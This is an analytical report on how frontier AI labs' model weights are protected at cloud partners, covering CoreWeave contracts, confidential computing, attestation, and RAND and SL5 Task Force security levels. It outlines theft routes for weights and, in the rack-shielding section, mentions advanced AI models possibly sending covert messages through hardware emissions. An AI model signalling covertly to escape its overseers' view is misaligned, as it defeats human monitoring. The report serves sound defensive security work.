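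OpenAI's bargaining position is fairly good under this clause, since CoreWeave earns a profit on each improvement and needs a reason to refuse. But "commercially impracticable" is vague. If CoreWeave invokes it and OpenAI disagrees, the two have to meet within ten days and look for a reasonable alternative, and the published text does not say what happens if they find none. Any change also requires a new document that both companies accept. A redacted passage at the end of the clause may settle some of these questions.

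Meta's contract with CoreWeave gives it weaker rights. CoreWeave "may choose" to provide a feature that Meta requests if it decides that the request is feasible. It promises not to materially decrease the security of the service, but it has to improve that security only as industry practice and the attached standards improve. If CoreWeave does materially decrease security, Meta's remedy is to terminate and recover prepaid fees.

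CoreWeave has also agreed not to replace OpenAI's hardware with a similar product if the change would harm security, and not to alter the technical specifications in an order form without OpenAI's written consent. A lab can therefore lock in some protections by putting them in the specifications.

### What happens after a theft

CoreWeave must notify OpenAI in writing without undue delay after learning of an incident, preserve the evidence and help with the investigation. The exact deadline is redacted, but the deadline for OpenAI to report incidents that affect CoreWeave is public, at 72 hours. Meta's contract bars CoreWeave from telling journalists, regulators or other outsiders about an incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires it. Outsiders might therefore never hear about a theft that neither company is legally required to disclose.

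Customers on standard terms may have less protection. CoreWeave's public *Data Processing Agreement* defines a security incident in terms of personal data. Stolen weights would probably not qualify, since they are not ordinarily considered personal data.

Copying the weights does not interrupt the service, so OpenAI would keep paying while it decided what to do. OpenAI can terminate for a material breach that CoreWeave fails to cure within a redacted period. CoreWeave warrants that it will comply with the Security Standards throughout the contract, so falling short of them is a breach, but OpenAI would still have to show that the breach was material. The contract automatically treats some other breaches as material, such as CoreWeave using OpenAI's name in publicity without approval. The published text has no equivalent for Exhibit E. A material violation of an order form does automatically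 count as a material breach, which is another reason for a lab to write its security requirements there.

It is also unclear what would count as curing a theft of weights. Within the cure period, CoreWeave could close the security gap the thief used, dismiss the technician responsible and tighten its controls, but it could not retrieve the copied weights. A court applying New York law, which governs the contract, would have to decide whether repairing the controls was enough to keep OpenAI bound.

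How much OpenAI could recover would depend on how a court classified the failure. Both contracts have a general cap on damages and a separate cap for security breaches, and CoreWeave redacted all the amounts. In OpenAI's contract, the caps do not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. In those cases OpenAI could also claim its own lost revenue, which it otherwise could not recover from CoreWeave. OpenAI would therefore argue that the weights were confidential information that CoreWeave had failed to protect, and CoreWeave would answer that the cap for security breaches exists for this situation. Both readings are plausible on the published wording.

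Meta cannot make the same argument, because under its contract a security breach is not a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave is liable to Meta only up to the cap for security, and generally not for lost profits. If a frontier model were stolen, lost profits could be the lab's largest loss. Under either contract, the customer could not recover damages for most harm to the public, for example if a hostile state used the model for cyberattacks.

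### Terms the public cannot read

CoreWeave may have agreed to screen its staff or admit OpenAI's inspectors, even though the main text of their contract doesn't say so. Such terms would naturally go in Exhibit E, but CoreWeave filed only the exhibit's title. Other clauses show that the Security Standards allow OpenAI to request a suspension of the service and require CoreWeave to keep none of OpenAI's data, subject to the law. The order forms, which would normally identify the machines and might name the sites, are also confidential. The exhibits and order forms override the main text where they conflict with it, so they could contain much stronger protection.

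CoreWeave told the regulator that the passages it removed were not material to investors and were of a kind it treats as private. It also needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms, which OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold. There is a security reason for the secrecy, since a published list of guards, sites and subcontractors would help an attacker, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the protection is any good.

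CoreWeave has other contracts, and their security terms may differ. A loan document in Boardroom Alpha's database refers to a master services agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI from March 2025, which the parties have since amended. Microsoft signed one with CoreWeave in February 2023, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about high-performance computing. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of the company's filings, lists additional master services agreements, in redacted form, without naming the customers. SpaceX has kept its agreements with Anthropic private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic obtained inspection rights at Colossus 1.

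### What Anthropic tells investors

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 of unauthorized access to its models by states and by insiders. Someone might get a job at the company under a false identity, or an outsider might pressure an employee to share sensitive data. Outsiders could recruit or pressure a provider's employees in the same ways.

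Anthropic also told investors that its reliance on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom creates dependencies and potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The main worries in that account are commercial, such as a cloud company favoring its own models when it sets prices or allocates capacity. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning about theft is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks theft is, and it doesn't show what its providers have agreed to do about it.

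## Who can reach the model weights in a partner's facility?

CoreWeave has promised not to copy OpenAI's weights or let its staff copy them. Whether a dishonest employee could still do so depends on how the machines handle the weights. Some partners also hold weights legitimately, because they license a lab's models or run them as a service for their own customers.

### From storage to chip

During training, a lab regularly saves the model's weights in files called checkpoints. To run the finished model, the lab's software copies a checkpoint from storage over the data center's network to servers that contain AI chips. Each server's ordinary processors and main memory, together called the host, receive the files and pass each chip its share of the weights. If the lab has encrypted the checkpoint, the server must also obtain the key.

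The table shows where the weights go in a typical rented cluster. The last column lists people who could in principle reach readable weights, whether or not the provider permits it.

| Where the weights are | Usual protection | Who could reach them in principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint in storage | Encryption on the drives | Storage administrators who can also use the key |
| Key store | Dedicated hardware that does not release the master keys | Developers of the key service; the lab's own administrators |
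| Network between servers | Encryption, depending on the equipment | Network administrators and cabling technicians, if the traffic is unencrypted; makers of network equipment |
| Host memory | Memory encryption on many newer processors, which does not hide data from host software | Host administrators, unless the design locks them out; technicians with special equipment; makers of processors and firmware |
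| Chip memory and compute cores | Isolation from the host, on some chips | Host administrators, where isolation is missing; technicians with special equipment; makers of chips and their firmware |

The stored checkpoint is the easiest to protect. A repair technician who steals an encrypted drive gets nothing useful without the key, and AWS does not let storage media leave its data centers until staff have wiped or destroyed them. An administrator of the storage service is more of a concern, since the service has to decrypt files for legitimate users. AWS lets customers encrypt data so that its services can use the customer's keys only with proof that the customer authorized the operation. A storage administrator who copied the encrypted files would still need a request that appeared to come from the lab. A thief with a lab administrator's stolen credentials could make such a request.

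A lab can also keep its keys in separate hardware under its own control. AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, for example, lists a service called CloudHSM for this purpose. But the server needs a key to decrypt the weights, and once they are decrypted, anyone who can read the server's memory can read them, no matter who holds the master key.

Network protection varies with the equipment. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, the network connecting servers with Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, encrypts all its traffic. AWS also encrypts traffic between its data centers, which matters because labs spread their models over many sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, most of them used for inference.

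If a model's weights fill two terabytes and each chip can hold 100 gigabytes of them, one copy occupies 20 chips, and a million chips could hold up to 50,000 copies. The real number would be lower, since chips also hold other data and do other work, but the lab would still have readable weights in thousands of racks. Each chip holds only a fragment, so a thief who broke into one would have to repeat the attack on the other 19 to get a full copy.

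In an ordinary cloud, the provider's administrators can reach model weights most easily through the host's memory. They usually can't do this on bare-metal servers like those OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. But the provider still maintains the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, and typically controls a small separate computer on the circuit board that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely.

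The weights have to be readable at the chip. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the calculation requires full access to them, because the chip multiplies them directly with the user's input. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model.

### People who never log in

Many people in a data center have no account on the lab's machines. Guards cannot read memory, but they can admit someone who can, or fail to notice what that person carries. Repair technicians have the best cover for attaching a device, because they have a legitimate reason to open a server. Stealing a chip would gain them little, because its memory loses its contents without power. But a local drive may still hold a copy of the weights, so the lab has to make sure that copy is encrypted too.

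Control-system engineers run the power and cooling, often from another location. They normally cannot access the weights, but they can shut down or damage machines, and a failure brings outside contractors into the building.

Chip and firmware makers may never enter the building, but they have considerable influence over its security, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, former government officials and data-center companies to make RAND's highest security level achievable. Someone who can modify a chip's firmware can switch off its other protections, including memory isolation and encryption. Someone who can alter the chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses them all. The draft requires chips to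 accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which stops a technician from installing altered firmware but makes the manufacturer's signing key a target.

### AWS's design without operator access

AWS has tried to prevent its own administrators from reading host memory. Its Nitro System, which underlies all the virtual machines it has launched since early 2018, has three main parts (AWS, 2024). Nitro cards are separate devices that handle storage, networking and system control, so these jobs no longer run on the customer's processors. A security chip checks the firmware when the server starts and protects it from unauthorized changes. A small hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, does little more than assign processors and memory and isolate customers from one another.

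AWS says that under its Nitro system, nobody can log in to the host or read a virtual machine's memory. Staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, none of which returns customer data, and the system logs each use. As a result, when a subtle fault appears, AWS engineers cannot examine the affected machine directly and may have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate test hardware.

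AWS (2026) told a conference that it had also written these restrictions into its service terms, so a customer has a contractual claim as well as a technical barrier. AWS also says its staff can deploy software to the machines that run its managed cluster software only through a trusted pipeline. The cluster software decides which programs run on which servers, so someone who controlled it might be able to start a program next to the model.

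Redford and Kuan (2023), consultants at the security firm NCC Group, reviewed the Nitro design for AWS in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* and found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims. Liguori lists those claims in English in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. AWS claims, among other things, that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that hosts run only software that AWS has tested and signed. The consultants also looked at what a malicious operator could do with authorized commands. They compared the likely damage to that of a small hardware failure, because temporary credentials expire quickly and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect.

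Redford and Kuan reviewed only the design. They interviewed AWS engineers and read AWS's documents, but did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They did not assess the hypervisor's code, the Nitro cards, the firmware or the physical security of the data centers. Their report is good evidence that AWS gives its operators no approved way to read customer data, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with a software flaw or access to the building.

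AWS has since addressed part of the question about code. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new component of the hypervisor that alone controls access to customer memory. AWS formally verified the component, which means engineers proved mathematically that it follows its specification in every case the proof covers, rather than testing a sample of cases. The proof covers starting, running and ending a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, work correctly. The component is available on servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's general-purpose processors, so it protects weights on an AI server only if the host uses that processor.

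### What Google and Azure offer

Google relies heavily on controlling what its employees and programs are allowed to do. Before software runs in its data centers, an automated check can require that it was built from code another engineer reviewed. Google calls this check Binary Authorization for Borg, after the system that distributes programs across its machines. If an engineer wrote a program to copy customer files, the check should stop it from running unless a colleague approved it or someone found a way around the check.

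Google's cloud customers can also receive logs of when Google's staff access their content, and for many services they can require Google to ask permission first. They can hold encryption keys outside Google and refuse individual requests to use them. These controls make secret access harder, but they work best for stored data, because a model needs its weights in readable form to run. They may also not apply to Google's chips elsewhere, such as the TPUs Anthropic leases through Broadcom. If another company runs the building, the people who open the machines may not work for Google.

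Azure sells virtual machines with confidential GPUs, which are meant to keep out Azure's own host administrators. The international telecommunications body ITU-T (2026) lists them as an example of a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where hardware protects data from the rest of the machine. The version Azure released in 2024 attached one Nvidia H100 chip to each virtual machine, which is too small for a frontier model. To use this protection for its largest models, OpenAI would need it to work across groups of connected chips.

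### How confidential computing and attestation work

In confidential computing on an Nvidia server, the main processor sets aside memory for the lab's virtual machine and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the processor, so the host software can read only encrypted data. The AI chip then proves its identity with a key that Nvidia built into it. The processor and the chip set up a temporary key and use it to encrypt the data that passes between them. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected area, calculates with them, and encrypts the results before the host can read them.

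A lab still has to know that a distant machine is really in this state before sending it the weights. Attestation provides that evidence. AWS (2025) introduced it for its virtual machines, including those with AI chips, in September of that year. Before then, a customer could remove its own administrators' access to a machine but had no way to verify that a given machine had that configuration. The process works as follows:

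1. The lab builds a machine image, a file with the operating system, the drivers and the program that runs the model. A tool calculates a measurement of its contents, a short number that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. The lab encrypts the weights and tells the key service to release the key only to machines with that measurement.
3. When a machine starts, a security component records the measurement of what actually loaded.
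4. The machine sends the key service a signed statement containing that measurement.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the two measurements. If they match, it releases the key and the machine decrypts the weights.

If a rogue engineer added a program that copied files to another server, the measurement would change and the machine would not receive the key. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS's presenters compare the signed statement to a passport. The comparison is apt because attestation shows what software the machine has loaded, but not whether that software has flaws. If the lab's approved program had a bug that let users extract the weights, the measurement would still match.

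Attestation is also only as reliable as whoever signs the statement. In AWS's version, AWS supplies the security component and usually the key service. The attestation lets a lab check that an individual AWS employee has not tampered with its machine, but it gives much less protection if AWS itself is the threat, for instance because a government compels it to cooperate or an intelligence agency has infiltrated several of its teams. AWS describes Nitro as confidential computing, but many researchers use the term for designs in which the customer does not have to trust the cloud company. An Azure machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia chip is closer to that definition, because the chip makers supply the evidence, not Microsoft.

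### Protection for Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips

AWS says its no-access design covers its Trainium servers as well as its servers with Nvidia chips. Trainium servers therefore have the Nitro barrier, encrypted traffic between servers, and attestation for the software on the host. However, AWS's descriptions focus on the server, and a barrier around the server does not mean that the chip protects its own memory from the host. With Trainium, the lab also relies on AWS alone for the chip, the server, the hypervisor and the attestation.

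AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS planned to extend Nitro's encryption beyond ordinary processors. AWS and Nvidia were working to do the same for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. According to ITPro's *AWS customers will be able to build multi-trillion parameter LLMs*, the Blackwell system can encrypt both the links between chips and the data passing from the processor to the chip. Encrypting the links matters for frontier models because the chips in a group constantly exchange data, and a technician could otherwise tap the links.

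Google showed that it could put TPUs in a protected environment when it announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service processes personal data from users' devices on TPUs and uses attestation to let the devices verify that they are connected to the right system. Google designed it to protect users' data when Google runs its own models. A lab that rents TPUs instead wants to hide its weights from Google, which designed the chips, and would need comparable protection on the particular machines it rents.

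A lab that rents Nvidia chips from a neocloud cannot count on anything like Nitro. The chips may support a protected mode, but it works only if the provider or the lab turns it on and the rest of the server supports it. A lab that wants this mode would do well to require it in the order form.

### The limits of hardware protection

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, points out that the report strongly recommends confidential computing for models at SL4 and SL5. The SL5 draft lists in detail what the hardware would have to do, and Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial chips fall short.

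One shortfall of Nvidia's Blackwell chip is that it relies on the protected mode of the ordinary Intel or AMD processor next to it to isolate its memory and check its code. If an attacker breaks that protected mode, the Nvidia chip's protection can fail as well. The draft instead requires a chip that controls access to its own memory, so that even someone with full control of the host cannot override it. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which customers do not have to trust the ordinary processor.

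Even if a chip runs only programs the lab has approved, a compromised host that could choose their order might combine them to extract the weights. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of numbers to another part of memory, and another might send that part to the host as a result. Each is harmless in its usual place, but together they could send out the weights. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved order, or engineers could merge operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy would work well for the full range of a lab's tasks.

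Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks they design a product to resist. Confidential computing in a rented building therefore protects a lab against many of the things a host administrator could do remotely, but much less against a technician who has time alone with the machine.

In 2025, university researchers in several separate projects defeated the memory protections of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost about a thousand dollars or less. All the attacks required physical access to the machine. In one, the team obtained keys that a processor uses to sign its attestation statements, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected. The team also showed that this undermined the assurances for Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fell outside their threat models.

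These were laboratory demonstrations, and an attacker in a working data center would have to get past guards and cameras unnoticed. Still, they weaken the argument that physical attacks on protected processors are too expensive to worry about. They also show that a lab cannot rule out tampering through attestation alone, because tampering can compromise the evidence that attestation relies on.

The SL5 draft would require tamper protection wherever readable data exists, including the chip's compute cores. For example, a chip might erase its memory when it detects someone opening it. Such features take years to develop, and engineers have to include them before the design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise labs to approach chip makers during the design stage and to test a sample of chips before accepting them. A lab that rents machines would find this hard, because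 its provider buys the chips. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

A partner with its own right to the weights does not need to break in to get them. Microsoft is the clearest example. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Those rights cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system that can match people across most kinds of work), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify the guardrails.

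OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on separate terms for "research IP", which meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models, as well as models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to research IP were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The weights and architecture of OpenAI's other models, and the code for running and adjusting them, did not count as research IP, and Microsoft kept its rights to them.

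On the most natural reading of the October terms, Microsoft's rights to a model's weights depend on whether OpenAI releases the model. If OpenAI finished a model in 2031 and used it only in its own laboratory, Microsoft would have no claim to the weights, because its rights to research would have ended. If OpenAI sold the same model to customers, Microsoft's license would cover it until the end of 2032. Before 2030, Microsoft could have rights even to an internal model. The distinction matters for security because Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab to need SL5 most when its own models can automate AI research, and the lab may keep such models in-house.

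The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's license nonexclusive. Microsoft's announcement did not mention research IP or the expert panel, so it is unclear whether those terms survived. OpenAI can now give other companies similar rights, which could put more copies of its weights outside its control.

A license does not necessarily give Microsoft the files, and neither announcement specified when OpenAI must hand them over or how Microsoft must protect them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud for its customers, so it has working copies of at least those models. Confidential computing would do little to protect OpenAI from Microsoft, because Microsoft's staff are authorized to handle the weights and could build a machine image that the key service would accept. OpenAI's protection therefore depends on Microsoft's internal access rules and on contract terms that the companies have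 not published.

Microsoft's license would also cover a model that OpenAI trained entirely on Oracle's or Amazon's machines, once that model became a product. If an attacker found Microsoft easier to break into, better security at OpenAI's other sites would not help.

### Models sold through a cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to labs' models through their own platforms. A business that already uses AWS, for example, can send questions to Claude and pay for it on its ordinary AWS bill. How much the cloud company handles depends on who runs the model behind the service.

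On Amazon Bedrock, AWS controls the accounts that hold the model weights. A lab delivers its model to AWS, and the Bedrock team copies it into accounts that the team owns and operates, one for each lab in each region. The lab cannot log in to those accounts. In an ordinary rented cluster, the lab is the customer and Nitro keeps AWS's operators out. On Bedrock, a team within AWS is in the customer's position, so Nitro alone does not separate Amazon from the weights.

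AWS has internal controls for this situation, including multi-person approval for sensitive operations and constant monitoring of its operators. Its non-exhaustive list of services that staff have no technical means of accessing does not include Bedrock. At the end of 2025 AWS described Mantle, a newer system for running Bedrock models that it had designed without operator logins. This should reduce the number of employees who could take the weights, but AWS still builds and deploys the software that uses them.

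Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents, and that OpenAI plans to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Distribution through AWS need not give AWS a licensed copy of the model, since OpenAI could run it on rented machines. But running the model on Trainium will place its weights in Amazon's data centers.

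Google runs Claude on its own infrastructure for customers of Vertex AI, its equivalent of Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic therefore depends on Google's controls over staff and code there, in addition to any protection it has arranged for the TPUs it rents.

Microsoft Foundry offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under different hosting arrangements. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, separately from the services that OpenAI runs. When Anthropic added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, customers bought access and paid through Azure, but Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure, so it could sell to Microsoft's customers without giving Microsoft the weights. That may change as Anthropic moves work to the Azure capacity it has committed to buy, although even then it could rent the machines and run Claude on them itself.

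## What do the highest security levels require of the building and its operator?

An ordinary cloud data center already meets most of RAND's building requirements for SL1 and SL2. From SL3 upward, the operator has to run the site differently, and at SL5 the building has to be designed specifically to protect the weights.

### What RAND adds at SL3, SL4 and SL5

At SL3, RAND has the lab keep its weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it shares with no other organization. A lab using a cloud needs a network set aside for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. Every route from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and search for hidden devices about once a month. RAND wants the lab or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner,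 to handle physical security, so a lab in colocation space could not simply rely on the landlord's guards.

SL3 also narrows access within the lab. Authorized staff cannot read the weights directly. They can use an interface that returns only the model's output, or run their own code on a server that sends out very little data. In RAND's example, the server sends out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is a tiny fraction of a model that takes up terabytes. RAND would give this kind of access to no more than 100 people and let no more than 20 copy the weights.

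SL3 requires any supplier whose staff or services could reach sensitive material to have security that matches the lab's own, and it bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Read strictly, the second rule means that a model a lab hands to Amazon's Bedrock team falls short of SL3, however well the lab guards its own copies.

At SL4, the lab must keep its weights only in protected setups that are physically separate from everything else. A setup can be a single server or a whole data center. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't provide this, though a more "boutique" service might. At a minimum, the lab's machines need their own room. Entering alone or in a pair requires further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Technicians must remove cameras, speakers and antennas from the hardware, and either remove the USB ports or seal them with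 epoxy. RAND also wants confidential computing that withstands physical attack, which commercial AI chips do not yet offer.

Hardware, such as low-capacity cables, also limits how fast data can leave an SL4 setup. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says the threshold needs more research. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. This is enough for roughly 800 tokens a second, far fewer than a data center serving millions of users produces. A lab could divide the site into many small setups, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5 percent of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

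At SL5 the lab keeps the weights on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves, including drives and paper, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. At that rate a thief would need 40 months to steal two terabytes. But RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because compressed or partial copies may still be useful. A tenth would take four months, so reviewing each transfer matters as much as the limit.

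Armed guards protect an SL5 area at all times, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs. The lab has to match the protection that the US government requires for its most closely held Top Secret information, but does not need government accreditation. If the system fails, staff may not plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if that means the system stays down. RAND expects any SL5 model that serves the public to run inside tamperproof devices that hold the weights and cannot release them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

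The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones, so the lists for SL4 and SL5 rest on divided expert judgment. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would much hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

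### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 draft in March 2026. It supplements the US government's general catalog of security controls, which FedRAMP also draws on, and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. For the rest, the Task Force plans to build on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of Fluidstack, which develops sites for Anthropic, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the contents.

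Because the draft is mainly for a lab that keeps its best models in-house, it covers training, research and internal use. The protected network has no connection to the outside and no publicly accessible parts. A lab could not sell a model online from such a network, and any copy it ran elsewhere for customers would not have SL5 protection.

#### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The protected network can link several sites, including offices. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the systems that work directly with the weights, such as those for training, inference and studying a model's internal workings. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Only tested and signed software runs in an enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run in confined environments outside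 the enclave, where the code doesn't need a full human review.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so a thief could extract the weights only slowly, even if every other defense failed and nobody noticed. The draft gives no figure, so a lab would set the limit according to the size of its model and how long it wants a theft to take. The lab could stay within the limit by processing results inside the enclave, for example by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. This defense works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and otherwise the lab needs different controls.

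#### The building and the racks

All hardware on the protected network must be in a "red zone". The operator builds it to the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Cooling, power and fire systems must pass through this barrier without leaving a gap. Radio shielding and dedicated power equipment keep signals from leaking, because an eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a machine is doing from its emissions or power use.

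People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. The draft bans wireless devices and requires all equipment to be hardwired. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. A hall of running servers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

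How much of ICD 705 applies depends on what the lab wants to protect. A lab that wants to protect only its weights might be able to relax the soundproofing, because terabytes of data can't be stolen by overhearing conversations, but a lab that also wants to protect its research ideas could not. ICD 705 was not written for AI data centers, and Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may call for an updated version.

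Inside the red zone, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding. The specification requires it to weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power. This would hinder a spy with a receiver inside the building. It would also hinder an AI model that tried to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions, which Thiergart and colleagues consider possible for advanced models. The Task Force has not decided whether racks need the full specification, or whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building.

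#### Who may enter

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Someone at that level must constantly escort everyone else, including outside vendors, and the operator logs everything the people being escorted do. At least one person at the highest level must help approve any operation on the weights.

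Keeping one such pair on duty around the clock would take at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large hall with several repairs at once would need many more escorts, unless most of the technicians had top-level status themselves.

To qualify for the top level, a person fills in a private version of the US government's security-clearance form, and interviewers talk to the person and their references. The person also accepts intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after leaving the job. Employers repeat the screening every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the lowest. For this screening they can use only sources legally open to private companies, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring.

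In a rented data center, many of these people work for the provider. CoreWeave's published terms with OpenAI don't require CoreWeave to screen them, so a lab that wanted SL5 in a CoreWeave data center would have to persuade the company to adopt the whole vetting system.

#### Suppliers

Under the draft, a lab writes the security features it needs into its purchase contracts, and its suppliers must pass the requirements on to their own subcontractors. The lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continually, and inspects critical hardware, for instance with X-rays, before use and periodically afterward. Hardware developers at outside companies also receive a sensitivity level. Where possible, the lab buys from more than one maker, so a single compromised company doesn't expose the whole system.

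When a lab rents machines, the provider would have to carry out most of these checks, and the lab would have to verify that it did.

### Who can supply each requirement

The table sorts the main requirements by who can meet them. "Lab alone" means the lab needs no help from its provider. The last column is a judgment about timing, based on which measures the Task Force says need years of preparation and on what each change would involve.

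| Who can supply it | Requirement | Level | Can a running site add it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab alone | Few copies of the weights, narrow interfaces, two-person approval of sensitive code | SL3 | Yes |
| Lab alone | Only tested and signed software in the weight enclave | SL5 | Yes, after much software work |
| Lab alone | Private vetting of its own staff | SL3 to SL5 | Yes, but it is slow to build up |
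| Facility's operator | Machines and network not shared with other customers | SL3 | Yes, if the operator has them to spare |
| Facility's operator | Two locked doors or guard posts on every route; regular sweeps | SL3 | Usually |
| Facility's operator | Separate room with no outside devices | SL4 | Yes, if there is space |
| Facility's operator | Hardware limit on outgoing data | SL4 and SL5 | Yes, but it restricts what work can run there |
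| Facility's operator | Technicians vetted to the top level, working in pairs | SL5 | Yes, but slowly |
| Facility's operator | Sealed and shielded enclosure with its own power equipment | SL5 | Doubtful; best settled before construction |
| Operator, or lab if it owns the machines | Shielded racks | SL5 | Best settled before purchase |
| Chip maker | Memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection in AI chips | SL4 and SL5 | No; settled before the chip's design is finished |
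| Government | Background checks beyond what private companies can do | SL5 | Yes, but it may take a government contract or a new law |
| Government | Encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency (NSA); access to trusted chip factories | SL5, where available | Equipment yes; chips only before purchase |

A lab that owns the building is also its operator and can make those changes itself, but it still depends on the chip maker and the government.

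The sealed enclosure is probably the hardest item to add later. A builder would have to make the barrier continuous around every existing pipe and cable, and an AI hall has many of both. The lab would probably have to move its work elsewhere during construction. Shielded racks would be easier to add, because a lab replaces its chips every few years and could order the racks at the same time, if the cooling and the floor could support them.

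It is unclear whether any existing site could be converted to SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes that US agencies study which government and commercial buildings they could convert, then build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. These sites could also house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training.

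Nevo ultimately wants full-scale SL5 data centers that the government owns and runs with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. He estimates that these would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would also release some of its anti-tamper technology to industry, help screen staff, and have the NSA and the CIA lead mock attacks on AI systems every quarter. A large government role is natural in Nevo's argument for a national program, but RAND also concluded in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, and the Task Force's draft acknowledges that private vetting may not be enough.

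### The highest level each arrangement could reach

Neither RAND nor the Task Force rates the four arrangements, so the ceilings below are inferences from their requirements and the usual division of control, assuming the lab does its own part well. RAND says that strength in one category of defense does not make up for a gap in another, so the weakest category sets the ceiling.

| Arrangement | Highest plausible level | What blocks the next level |
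| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cloud | SL2 | The lab shares machines and networks with other customers |
| Dedicated cluster run by the provider | SL3 on usual terms; SL4 with a custom service | The provider controls the building's design, the technicians and the purchase of chips |
| Leased building, lab's own machines | SL4; SL5 only if the landlord builds for it and gives up control of entry | Most buildings lack the sealed enclosure, and the landlord's staff may still have access |
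| Building the lab owns | SL5 eventually | Suitable chips do not exist yet, and private vetting may be too weak |

These are upper limits, not estimates of what any lab has achieved. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so a lab could perhaps claim SL4 on current chips even though they are weak against physical attack.

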